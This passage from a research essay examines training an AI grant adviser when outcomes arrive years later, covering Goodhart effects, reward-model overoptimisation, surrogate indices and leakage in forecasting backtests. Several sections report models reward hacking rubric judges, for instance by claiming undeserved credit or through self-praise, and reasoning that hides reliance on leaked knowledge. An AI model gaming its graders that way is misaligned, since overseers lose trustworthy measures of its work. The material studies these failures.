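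Choosing from more candidates widens the gap between the winner's apparent and true value, from 1.1 to 2.3 in the first example, because it selects for large errors as well as good projects. But the winner's true value also rises, so with errors like these, a larger pool never does harm, even though the winners fall further short of the foundation's expectations.

This changes if the judge occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose one project in 1,000, regardless of its quality, uses a phrase that earns it 20 extra points. Among 10 candidates, the chance that any has the phrase is only 1%. Among 1,000, the chance is 63%, and a project with the phrase will beat every project without it.

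| Candidates | Apparent value of the winner, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | True value if 1 in 1,000 gets 20 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

In the last column, choosing from 1,000 candidates gives a worse result than choosing from 10. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, with no limit on their size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if independent errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average of all candidates, the same as choosing at random.

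Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, partly by scoring tens of thousands of texts, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but they could observe only the scores, not the errors, and they thought the errors were probably not independent of true value. A rubric score can't have heavy tails in the strict sense because it can't exceed 1, but it can still reward the wrong things.

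An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change the ranking. If the judge overrates every project by 2 points, the foundation makes the same choices but expects too much from all of them. Overrating only projects on fashionable subjects does change the ranking. Averaging the scores of several judges removes much of the error if they make different mistakes, but none of it if they all overrate the same subjects.

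Differences between requests can also make a judge look better than it is at choosing among answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 requests and compared the scores with reference grades. The overall correlation was 0.47, but much of this came from requests on which all four answers were good or all four were bad. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved over a random choice.

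Part of the problem was that two answers to the same request got identical scores 67% of the time. In a separate test with two answers per request, Landesberg asked the judge which was better, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. That test included some very easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent with four answers. Still, the foundation should check whether its judge can rank projects of the same kind. A judge might look accurate overall just by rating surveys, which usually succeed, above vaccine trials, which usually don't.

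### Overoptimisation in experiments

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so hard that it keeps rising while the true outcome stalls or worsens. Measuring it with human judgements would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were improving. The small model's score kept rising even after the large model's score had peaked and begun to fall.

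They described this with a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original's. For picking the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score is

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best of 10 answers would have a true score of 0.83, the best of about 150 would reach the peak of 1.0, and the best of 60,000 would drop to 0.66. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

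Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, since ordinary random errors can't cause one. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving the answers. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

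More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as a selection problem much like the one above and prove that the average gain in true value is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true values and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Even if every answer were relevant (p = 1), doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

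They tested the predicted shape with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. When the comparisons were error-free, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gains achieved. This is a problem for a foundation that wants to train its judge on outcomes instead of opinions, because it would have only 400 outcomes after ten years of grants.

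#### Rubrics in medicine and science

These experiments used general requests and a single overall score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics scored by either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three panel models rejected.

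With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve. The weak judge typically gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a point the answer never made. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

The strong judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer for 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91).

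A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised mistakes or padding. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can mislead. A grant adviser trained this way might write long recommendations that mention every risk and comparable project while becoming worse at telling which risks matter.

The panel consisted of models, which may share some of the judges' faults, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this uncertainty by building a known fault into the judge. They added a bonus for one irrelevant feature of an answer, such as certain words or self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus.

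The model learned to exploit the fault in six of eight settings, starting as early as step 68 of training and as late as step 478. It tended to start sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature, because training then reinforced both together. On a separate medical test, the original model scored 42.8%. Training with the clean judge raised the score to 47.4%, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1%.

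Goel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in research plans. The model's grades for its own plans kept rising, but grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge after about step 120. The plans were becoming more complicated, and the self-grader was poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100, which the experts preferred.

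So training on a judge's scores can produce real improvement, but only up to a point, and the judge's own scores don't show when to stop. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ways to postpone that point, including combining several reward models, leaving out random criteria at each training step and repairing rubrics before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when it could read the rubric, and this similarity stopped increasing at roughly the same time as the panel's score. For the foundation, that would show when the adviser had stopped learning the rubric, but not whether the rubric predicted successful grants.

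### What delay adds

Developers usually discover a bad judge of computer code within days, because somebody runs the program and it fails. They can then correct the judge and start again from an earlier version of the model. With grants, a bad judge could influence training for years before the first outcome was known.

The latest that exploitation began in the experiments by Wang and colleagues was step 478. If each training step took ten minutes, a model would reach that step in a little over three days. If the foundation retrained its adviser every week, it would retrain it 104 times before learning the results of the first grants.

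Even then, the results might not reveal the problem. Suppose the faulty judge has caused a disastrous fall in the success rate, from 50% to 30%. As with a rise from 50% to 70%, the foundation needs about 90 outcomes under each policy to detect this reliably. It may already have 90 from its old policy, but making 90 grants with the new adviser takes two and a quarter years, and the last outcomes arrive two years after that. During those four and a quarter years, it would make 170 grants on bad advice. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take decades.

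Delay also weakens the usual remedy, which is to retrain the judge on fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the true score by βd log k. They assume that each round brings new information about what people really want. The foundation could ask its staff for new opinions every week, which would correct the judge wherever the staff knew better. But outcomes arrive so slowly that the foundation could use them for only five successive revisions in ten years.

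### Who checks the judge?

If outcomes arrive too late to check the judge, the foundation could check it with a second model, but then something has to check the second model. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article about AI tools that help people find out what is true, describes this regress. If AI systems evaluate their successors, small errors in the early systems may shrink over time or grow into worse problems. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for powerful tools that lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing.

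Suppose the first judge gives applications slightly higher scores for being polished, and the foundation uses its scores to train a second judge. The second judge will learn the same bias and may add a fault of its own. A third judge trained on the second one's scores could learn both. Agreement among the three would then be weak evidence that any of them was right.

Forethought thinks most tools can become fairly useful before this matters, because the underlying models already have sensible judgement. The difficulty comes when developers try to make a tool excellent and can't measure excellence. Forethought expects less trouble with ordinary forecasting, where tools can build a track record, but mentions very long-range forecasts as a case where a right answer exists but is hard to obtain. A two-year grant falls between these two kinds of forecast.

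Checking a judge against people can stop the regress, but a small check may be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 sample cases. On the full set of 54, it agreed on only 51.9%. The developers could see the drop because they had labels for all 54. The foundation could get staff opinions on any number of applications, but it would still have to wait for outcomes to learn whether the staff were right.

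The main reply to the regress is that judging work is often easier than producing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly check whether it works. If a weaker judge can reliably check a stronger system, each generation of AI can supervise the next. But Wei adds that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

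For grants, some of the judge's tasks are clearly easier than the adviser's. Noticing that a budget doesn't add up, or that a recommendation ignores an obvious risk, takes less skill than writing a good recommendation. A judge could improve the adviser's work in these respects, and the experts' preference for the trained model's research plans suggests that the improvement would be real.

But the most important part of a recommendation is a forecast of whether the project will succeed. Until the outcome is known, the judge can check that forecast only by making its own from the same information.

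*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts can judge research proposals in advance. The proposals were ideas for research on language models, some from human experts and some from an AI system. Other experts had already scored them on a ten-point scale. Forty-three researchers were each randomly assigned one idea and spent about 100 hours carrying it out. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

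| Average overall score | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had looked better at first, but they lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure. The human ideas' scores barely changed, except for the overall score. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting afterwards. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. The later reviewers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had overlooked.

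Random errors by individual reviewers would mostly cancel out across 24 AI ideas, so the fall looks more like a mistake about the whole group, which adding more reviewers wouldn't fix. The study is limited because all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the final scores were still opinions, although informed by results. Also, once the ideas had been carried out, the human ideas' lead over the AI ideas wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of the quality of ideas from current models. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting results is more likely to still apply.

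This also affects how much weight to give Goel and colleagues' research plans. In 73% of comparisons, experts thought the trained model's plan would lead to better results, but nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts were making the same kind of prediction that the reviewers in the other study made poorly.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict an idea's success from past projects with known results. Such a judge would use information that neither the applicant nor an ordinary reviewer has, but those projects would have to finish first.

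## Predicting late outcomes from early indicators

The foundation waits two years for outcomes, but after six months it knows whether a project's team has hired everyone it needs and whether any data have come in. These are early indicators, which are measured soon after a decision to predict its later outcome. Unlike an automated judge's score, an early indicator adds information that wasn't in the application, such as the lead scientist's resignation in month four. With six-month indicators, the foundation could revise its adviser before every annual round from 2028, which would give ten revisions by 2037 instead of five.

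### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often face the same delay. A trial of a cancer drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers may instead measure whether tumours shrink. A measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint.

A surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer on average, but a drug that shrinks tumours could still shorten lives by damaging the heart. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets out a stricter standard that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Under this standard, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

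The main requirement is that the surrogate carries the whole effect of the treatment. Let W be 1 for patients who receive the treatment and 0 for the others, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Then

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Once a doctor knows a patient's S, learning which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of Y.

In practice, researchers check four things: the treatment affects the outcome, it affects the surrogate, the surrogate predicts the outcome, and the treatment has no further effect on the outcome after they adjust for the surrogate. Checking them requires a completed trial that measured the late outcomes the surrogate was supposed to replace. The result may not apply to the next drug. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a marker can meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for others.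 *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

### The surrogate index

A single indicator rarely carries the whole effect of anything. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. Their method uses two sets of data. The past cases include background facts X, early indicators S and final outcomes Y. The new experiment includes X, S and the treatment W, but its outcomes haven't arrived yet. There are three steps:

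1. From the past cases, estimate the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This is the average outcome of cases with those indicators and that background.
2. Calculate the index for every case in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average index in the two arms of the experiment. The difference is the predicted effect on the late outcome.

Suppose that 70% of the foundation's past projects with a full team at six months succeeded, compared with 30% of the others. The foundation now offers mentors to a random half of its new grantees. Six months later, 80% of the mentored projects have a full team, compared with 60% of the rest. The average index is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 with mentors and 0.54 without, so mentoring should raise the success rate by 8 percentage points. The foundation has this estimate eighteen months before the outcomes are known.

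The index also reduces noise because it excludes the effects of luck after month six. By the same calculation as for the two grant policies, detecting an 8-point rise from final outcomes would take about 590 grants in each arm, or about thirty years at 40 grants a year across both arms. Detecting it from the index would take about 80 grants in each arm, or about four years, if the figures of 70% and 30% are accurate.

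These savings depend on three assumptions. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", | means "among cases with the same", and G indicates whether a case comes from the past data or the new experiment.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) \| X, in the experiment | Among similar cases, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would do with or without it |
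| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y \| S, X, in the experiment | The indicators carry the whole effect of the treatment |
| Comparability | G ⊥ Y \| S, X | Cases with the same indicators and background have the same range of outcomes in both sets of data |

The past data must also include similar cases for every combination of indicators and background in the experiment. Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness, but nobody can test surrogacy or comparability from these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

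### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment with known results. In the late 1980s, a California programme called GAIN helped welfare recipients find work. The trial in Riverside county had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

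The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the early ones. They used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme, to estimate how nine-year employment depended on background and on early records of work, earnings and welfare payments. They then applied that relationship to Riverside.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
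|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the effect was large at first but then faded. Assuming after six quarters that the effect would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index's prediction, made with the same six quarters of data, was off by only 0.3 points. It also predicted that quarterly earnings would rise by $239, and the actual rise was $249.

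This is a strong result, but the test was easier than the foundation's problem. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome had already happened, whereas none of a grant's eventual success has happened when the foundation has to predict it. The accuracy also depended heavily on the number of quarters used, and someone using the method in 1990 wouldn't have known that six were enough.

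Because they had the full records, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of indicators, surrogacy passed the test, since being in the programme made a further difference of only 0.4 points, well within chance variation. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside later had employment rates 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same background and early records, a gap of three standard errors. The predicted effect could still be accurate, because a gap that is the same size in the treatment and control groups cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The gap causes an error only if it varies with the indicators that the treatment changed.

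Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so most of the apparent precision comes from the assumption.

In another encouraging case, the marketing study *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, index estimates were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting customers by their early revenue alone didn't detectably beat the company's existing policy.

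### How a good indicator can give the wrong answer

Suppose the foundation scores projects on early publication and eventual benefit. In past grants, each extra unit of early publication was associated with 2 extra units of benefit. A new policy pays teams a bonus for publishing early. It raises early publication by 1 unit, but teams also abandon slower, more valuable experiments, which directly reduces benefit by 3 units.

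Predicted effect: 2 × 1 = +2

True effect: 2 × 1 − 3 = −1

The foundation would adopt a harmful policy, and a larger experiment would only make it more confident in the +2. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes this danger. Confidence intervals from an index are often much narrower than those from real long-term outcomes, but they don't account for errors in the assumptions.

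An index can also fail without any direct harm. Skilled teams may publish early and also produce more benefit, even if early publication contributes nothing. Past data would still link early publication to benefit, but paying teams to publish early would not increase the benefit. More indicators can capture more of the routes by which a policy affects the outcome, but a hidden cause that affects both the indicators and the outcome can still bias the prediction, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains.

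The standard example of a misleading early indicator is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress the extra beats, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. From 1986 to 1989, the trial tested this with more than 1,700 patients at 27 centres. It first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the matching placebos.

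The count of extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs lowered that count but still killed patients. The drugs could themselves cause dangerous heart rhythms, which the count didn't measure.

Other medical indicators have held up better. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* examined a randomised trial in a cancer of the upper throat. The indicator was progression-free survival, meaning that a patient was alive and the cancer hadn't worsened. Measured at two or three years, it met Prentice's criteria for survival at five years. The treatment had no significant further effect on five-year survival, either among patients who had relapsed or died by the two- or three-year mark or among those who hadn't. The analysis could have missed a further effect, and this was only one trial. The indicator also had an advantage over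 extra heartbeats, because it counts early deaths, which are part of the outcome.

### Learning from partial signals at Spotify

These methods estimate the effect of one treatment at a time, but an improvement loop has to keep choosing among new options while the results of earlier choices are still coming in. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, built such a loop for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The company wanted to recommend shows that people would keep returning to. It measured this by counting the days a listener played a show in the 60 days after discovering it, so a show released last week would have no 60-day results.

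The method uses older shows with complete records to estimate how often listeners typically return on each of the 60 days, and how return rates on different days are related. For example, a show that keeps its listeners through the first week may also tend to keep them in the eighth. These estimates are the starting prediction for a new show. As each day's listening data arrive, a statistical model updates the prediction for the remaining days and the uncertainty around it. Each listener contributes a day of evidence for every day since they found the show, so someone who found it three weeks ago contributes 21 days.

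Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on regret, the reward lost while learning. Early signals multiply this limit by e⁻ⱽ, where V is how much information they add about a show's true quality beyond what completed outcomes provide. In a simple case with one normally distributed signal and no completed outcomes, this factor is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the signal and true quality. A correlation of 0.6 lowers the limit by only 20%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it by 56%. Moderately good indicators therefore reduce the limit less than their correlations might suggest.

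In simulations using real listening records for 200 shows, the method did almost as well as a hypothetical learner that saw every 60-day outcome immediately. A learner that waited for complete outcomes made no progress until day 60. Another, which counted only whether people came back the next day, kept making poor choices throughout. The method relied on a starting prediction based on past shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that prediction with an uninformative one, the method did about as badly as the learner that waited.

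Spotify then ran a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, each recommendation shown led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days than under the old system, which learned only from complete 60-day records. Across all shows the gain was over 10%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows, so a company that judged the change by new shows tried would have counted it as a small loss. Zhang and colleagues measured the actual 60-day listening, which makes these gains more convincing than a prediction from an index.

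### Training AI agents on early signals

Researchers have begun to train AI agents in similar ways. The critics described earlier, which predict a run's result while the agent is still working, closely resemble the surrogate index, with the unfinished run as the early indicator. Liu and colleagues define the quantity to estimate as Pr(z = 1 | hₜ), where z is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t.

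*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) has the agent produce its own indicators. Once a run has finished and its result is known, the agent assesses how much progress each step made. Training then rewards progress as well as final success, and teaches the agent to make similar assessments during a run. This improved success rates in a simulated shop, simulated household tasks and the puzzle game Sokoban. Runs in all three finish quickly, so the agent has many completed cases to learn from.

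Delayed consequences are harder for language models to handle than immediate ones. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tested models by having them buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If a restaurant customer receives less than it ordered, it orders less in later weeks. Only three of 16 leading models made more profit on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

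The records contained early signs of trouble, but the models rarely used them. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs in which poor deliveries drove customers away. In 21.4% of the runs, the model wrote that its own short deliveries were the reason for falling orders. In just 3.7%, it also protected all its customers from further shortfalls within three days. So an agent may have a good indicator, interpret it correctly and still not change what it does.

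Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a smaller model. Rewarding it for daily measures of good restocking raised the daily scores but lowered the 90-day result. Letting the model practise by continuing from points in recorded runs worked better. On a business the model hadn't seen, the share of runs losing more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could have been luck.

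### When an improvement loop can use early indicators

The evidence supports using early indicators in an AI improvement loop if there are many completed past cases, the actions are of a familiar kind, and someone regularly checks the predictions against late outcomes.

The number of cases needed depends on how many indicators the index combines. If half the grants had a full team at six months, the foundation's estimate of the 40-point gap in success rates would have a standard error of about 10 points after 80 completed grants and about 5 after 400. That many grants would be enough for one indicator, but not for the dozens of daily signals in Spotify's model, which used millions of listening records. Records of ordinary past grants can also mislead because of hidden causes, such as skilled teams. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer to build an index from past experiments, but this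 takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. They report that most platforms have too few long experiments, although large platforms run more than 10,000 short ones a year.

For familiar actions, early results are often a good guide. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months 95% of the time. But two months is much shorter than two years, and companies tend to stop obviously harmful experiments early, so they have few long records of harm. There are also important exceptions. In one, Facebook removed some of its quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

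Regular checks against true outcomes can catch such reversals, even if they cover only some cases. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) combines predictions with a limited number of true outcomes. If h is the predicted outcome, Y the true one and ρ the probability of checking it, the method uses h for unchecked cases and h + (Y − h)/ρ for checked ones. Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the chance of a check is 25% and the project will fail, so Y = 0. The method records 0.7 if nobody checks and 0.7 − 0.7/0.25 = −2.1 if somebody does. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × (−2.1) = 0, which is the true outcome, so bad predictions make the estimates noisier but don't bias them on average.

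This saves money on measurement, but Lee and Kosorok assume that a check gives its result immediately. The foundation would still have to wait for each project to finish. Suppose the index predicts a 62% success rate for mentored projects and the true rate is 50%. Detecting the error reliably would take about 136 mentored grants. Even if every project had a mentor, making that many grants would take more than three years, and the last outcomes would arrive two years after that.

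An AI system that searches for new actions is more likely to break the familiarity condition than any other. An index describes how indicators and outcomes moved together under past actions, most of which people chose for reasons other than raising the index. The system keeps the actions with the highest predicted outcomes, and the easiest way to raise a prediction may be to change the indicator without changing the outcome. Doing so would be overoptimisation, with the early indicator as the proxy. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a link between engagement after 7 days and after 60 days, then sends users a notification every seventh day. Engagement after 7 days rises, but its link to engagement after 60 days no longer holds.

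The foundation can't solve this by refusing to use the index for projects whose indicators lie outside the range of past cases, because a project can reach a familiar value in a new way. A full team at six months looks the same in the data whether good scientists wanted to join or a new funding rule penalised vacancies and the project hired whoever was available. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) notes that there is little research on predicting the long-term value of policies that include new actions.

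An adviser that only ranks ordinary applications stays fairly close to past experience, at least until applicants learn which early results it rewards. An adviser that invents new ways of funding research moves further from that experience, so the foundation must wait two years for some late outcomes from each new kind of grant before it can rely on the index for it.

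## Getting outcomes from past records and simulations

If the foundation made 40 grants a year from 2005 to 2024, its files hold 800 finished projects. An adviser could read the old applications, forecast each result and get its scores the same evening, because the two years have already passed. A simulator could also supply outcomes for grants that nobody has made. Both methods remove the wait, but the adviser will learn little if the old cases reveal their outcomes or the simulated world differs too much from the real one.

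### Learning to forecast from old news

Researchers have tried this mostly with news events, which produce outcomes much faster than grants do. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues describe a method they call Foresight Learning:

1. Choose a past date and collect news articles published by then, leaving out any without a clear date.
2. Using only those articles, write a yes-or-no question about an event that later news should settle.
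3. Give the articles and the question to the model in training, which reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It does this four times.
4. Have a second model, the resolver, read later news and decide whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts.
5. Score the four forecasts and adjust the model to make the reasoning behind the better ones more likely.

The reward is the log score. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the score is

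y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

A perfect forecast has a log score of 0, and every other forecast scores less. Suppose the four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The 0.9 forecast scores −0.11 if the event happened, 0.19 above the average of the four, and −2.30 if it didn't, 0.79 below the average. As with the Brier score, honest forecasts do best on average, but the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of exactly 0 for an event that happened would score minus infinity, so the researchers kept all forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999.

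Unlike an automated judge, the resolver has access to the later outcome, so its verdict contains information that the forecaster couldn't have worked out from the articles.

The training set contained 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test questions were later. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 before training to 0.179 after. The untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The trained model also beat the 0.211 scored by an untrained model seven times its size. The average gap between the trained model's probabilities and how often the events happened was 10 percentage points, down from 22 before training.

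The events took between a few days and several weeks to resolve, so seven months of news yielded 5,120 outcomes. The foundation would need 128 years to collect that many. The researchers trained on a finished archive and didn't test a loop that keeps learning as new events resolve.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The search tools hid anything published after each question's date. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that training on past share prices raised a small model's score from 24.0 to 47.0, and that a larger trained model beat every leading model tested.

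*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang et al., 2026) replays each event at several dates, so that a model forecasts it again as more news comes in. The 12 models using search tools had Brier scores about a tenth lower in the last third of an event's life than in the first third, although all 12 still did worse than market prices. The foundation could replay its projects this way, with one forecast at the application stage and another at six months. This would give it more forecasts to score, but still only 800 outcomes.

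### How later knowledge gets in

Testing a forecaster on past events is called backtesting, and it works only if the forecaster has no information about what happened. A current model's training data includes a great deal of text written after 2005. If one of the foundation's old grants led to a famous vaccine, the model will forecast its success accurately because that text describes the outcome. This problem, called leakage, means the forecast is not evidence of good judgement.

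Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models did better on events their training data could have covered than on later events, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

Later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about events in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped in September. On events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

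Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. In models trained to reason at length, almost 99% of the written reasoning contained no forbidden reference, yet these models benefited more from later knowledge than other models did.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling a leak-free forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. Suppose the leak-free forecast is 0.4 and the event happened, so the Brier score is 0.36 (lower is better). If the leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 0.7 and the Brier score drops to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². For a given w, the score drops furthest when the outcome was a surprise, and an adviser has most to learn from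 surprises.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this can't measure leakage, because a model also has legitimate background knowledge that is freshest around that date. They tested five leading models on questions that had all resolved after the models' training data ended. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which would count as leakage under the usual check.

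A better test is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff date, or to compare the model with a similar one whose data end earlier. Zhang and Stadie used these methods on five models that had looked suspicious and found no significant leakage at the dates they tested. Backtests can therefore be trustworthy, but a good score isn't enough to show that a particular backtest is.

#### Leaks through questions and search results

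Some leaks don't depend on the model's memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025, and that the question has already been resolved, can deduce that the answer is no. The foundation's files could have a similar flaw. If only failed projects close early, any project from last year with a recorded outcome must have failed.

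Search engines are another source of leaks. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology still ranked near the top. The pages were old, but the ranking probably reflected interest that began with the pandemic. The answer to one training question can also reveal the answer to another, since a model that learns who won an election also learns who won the primary.

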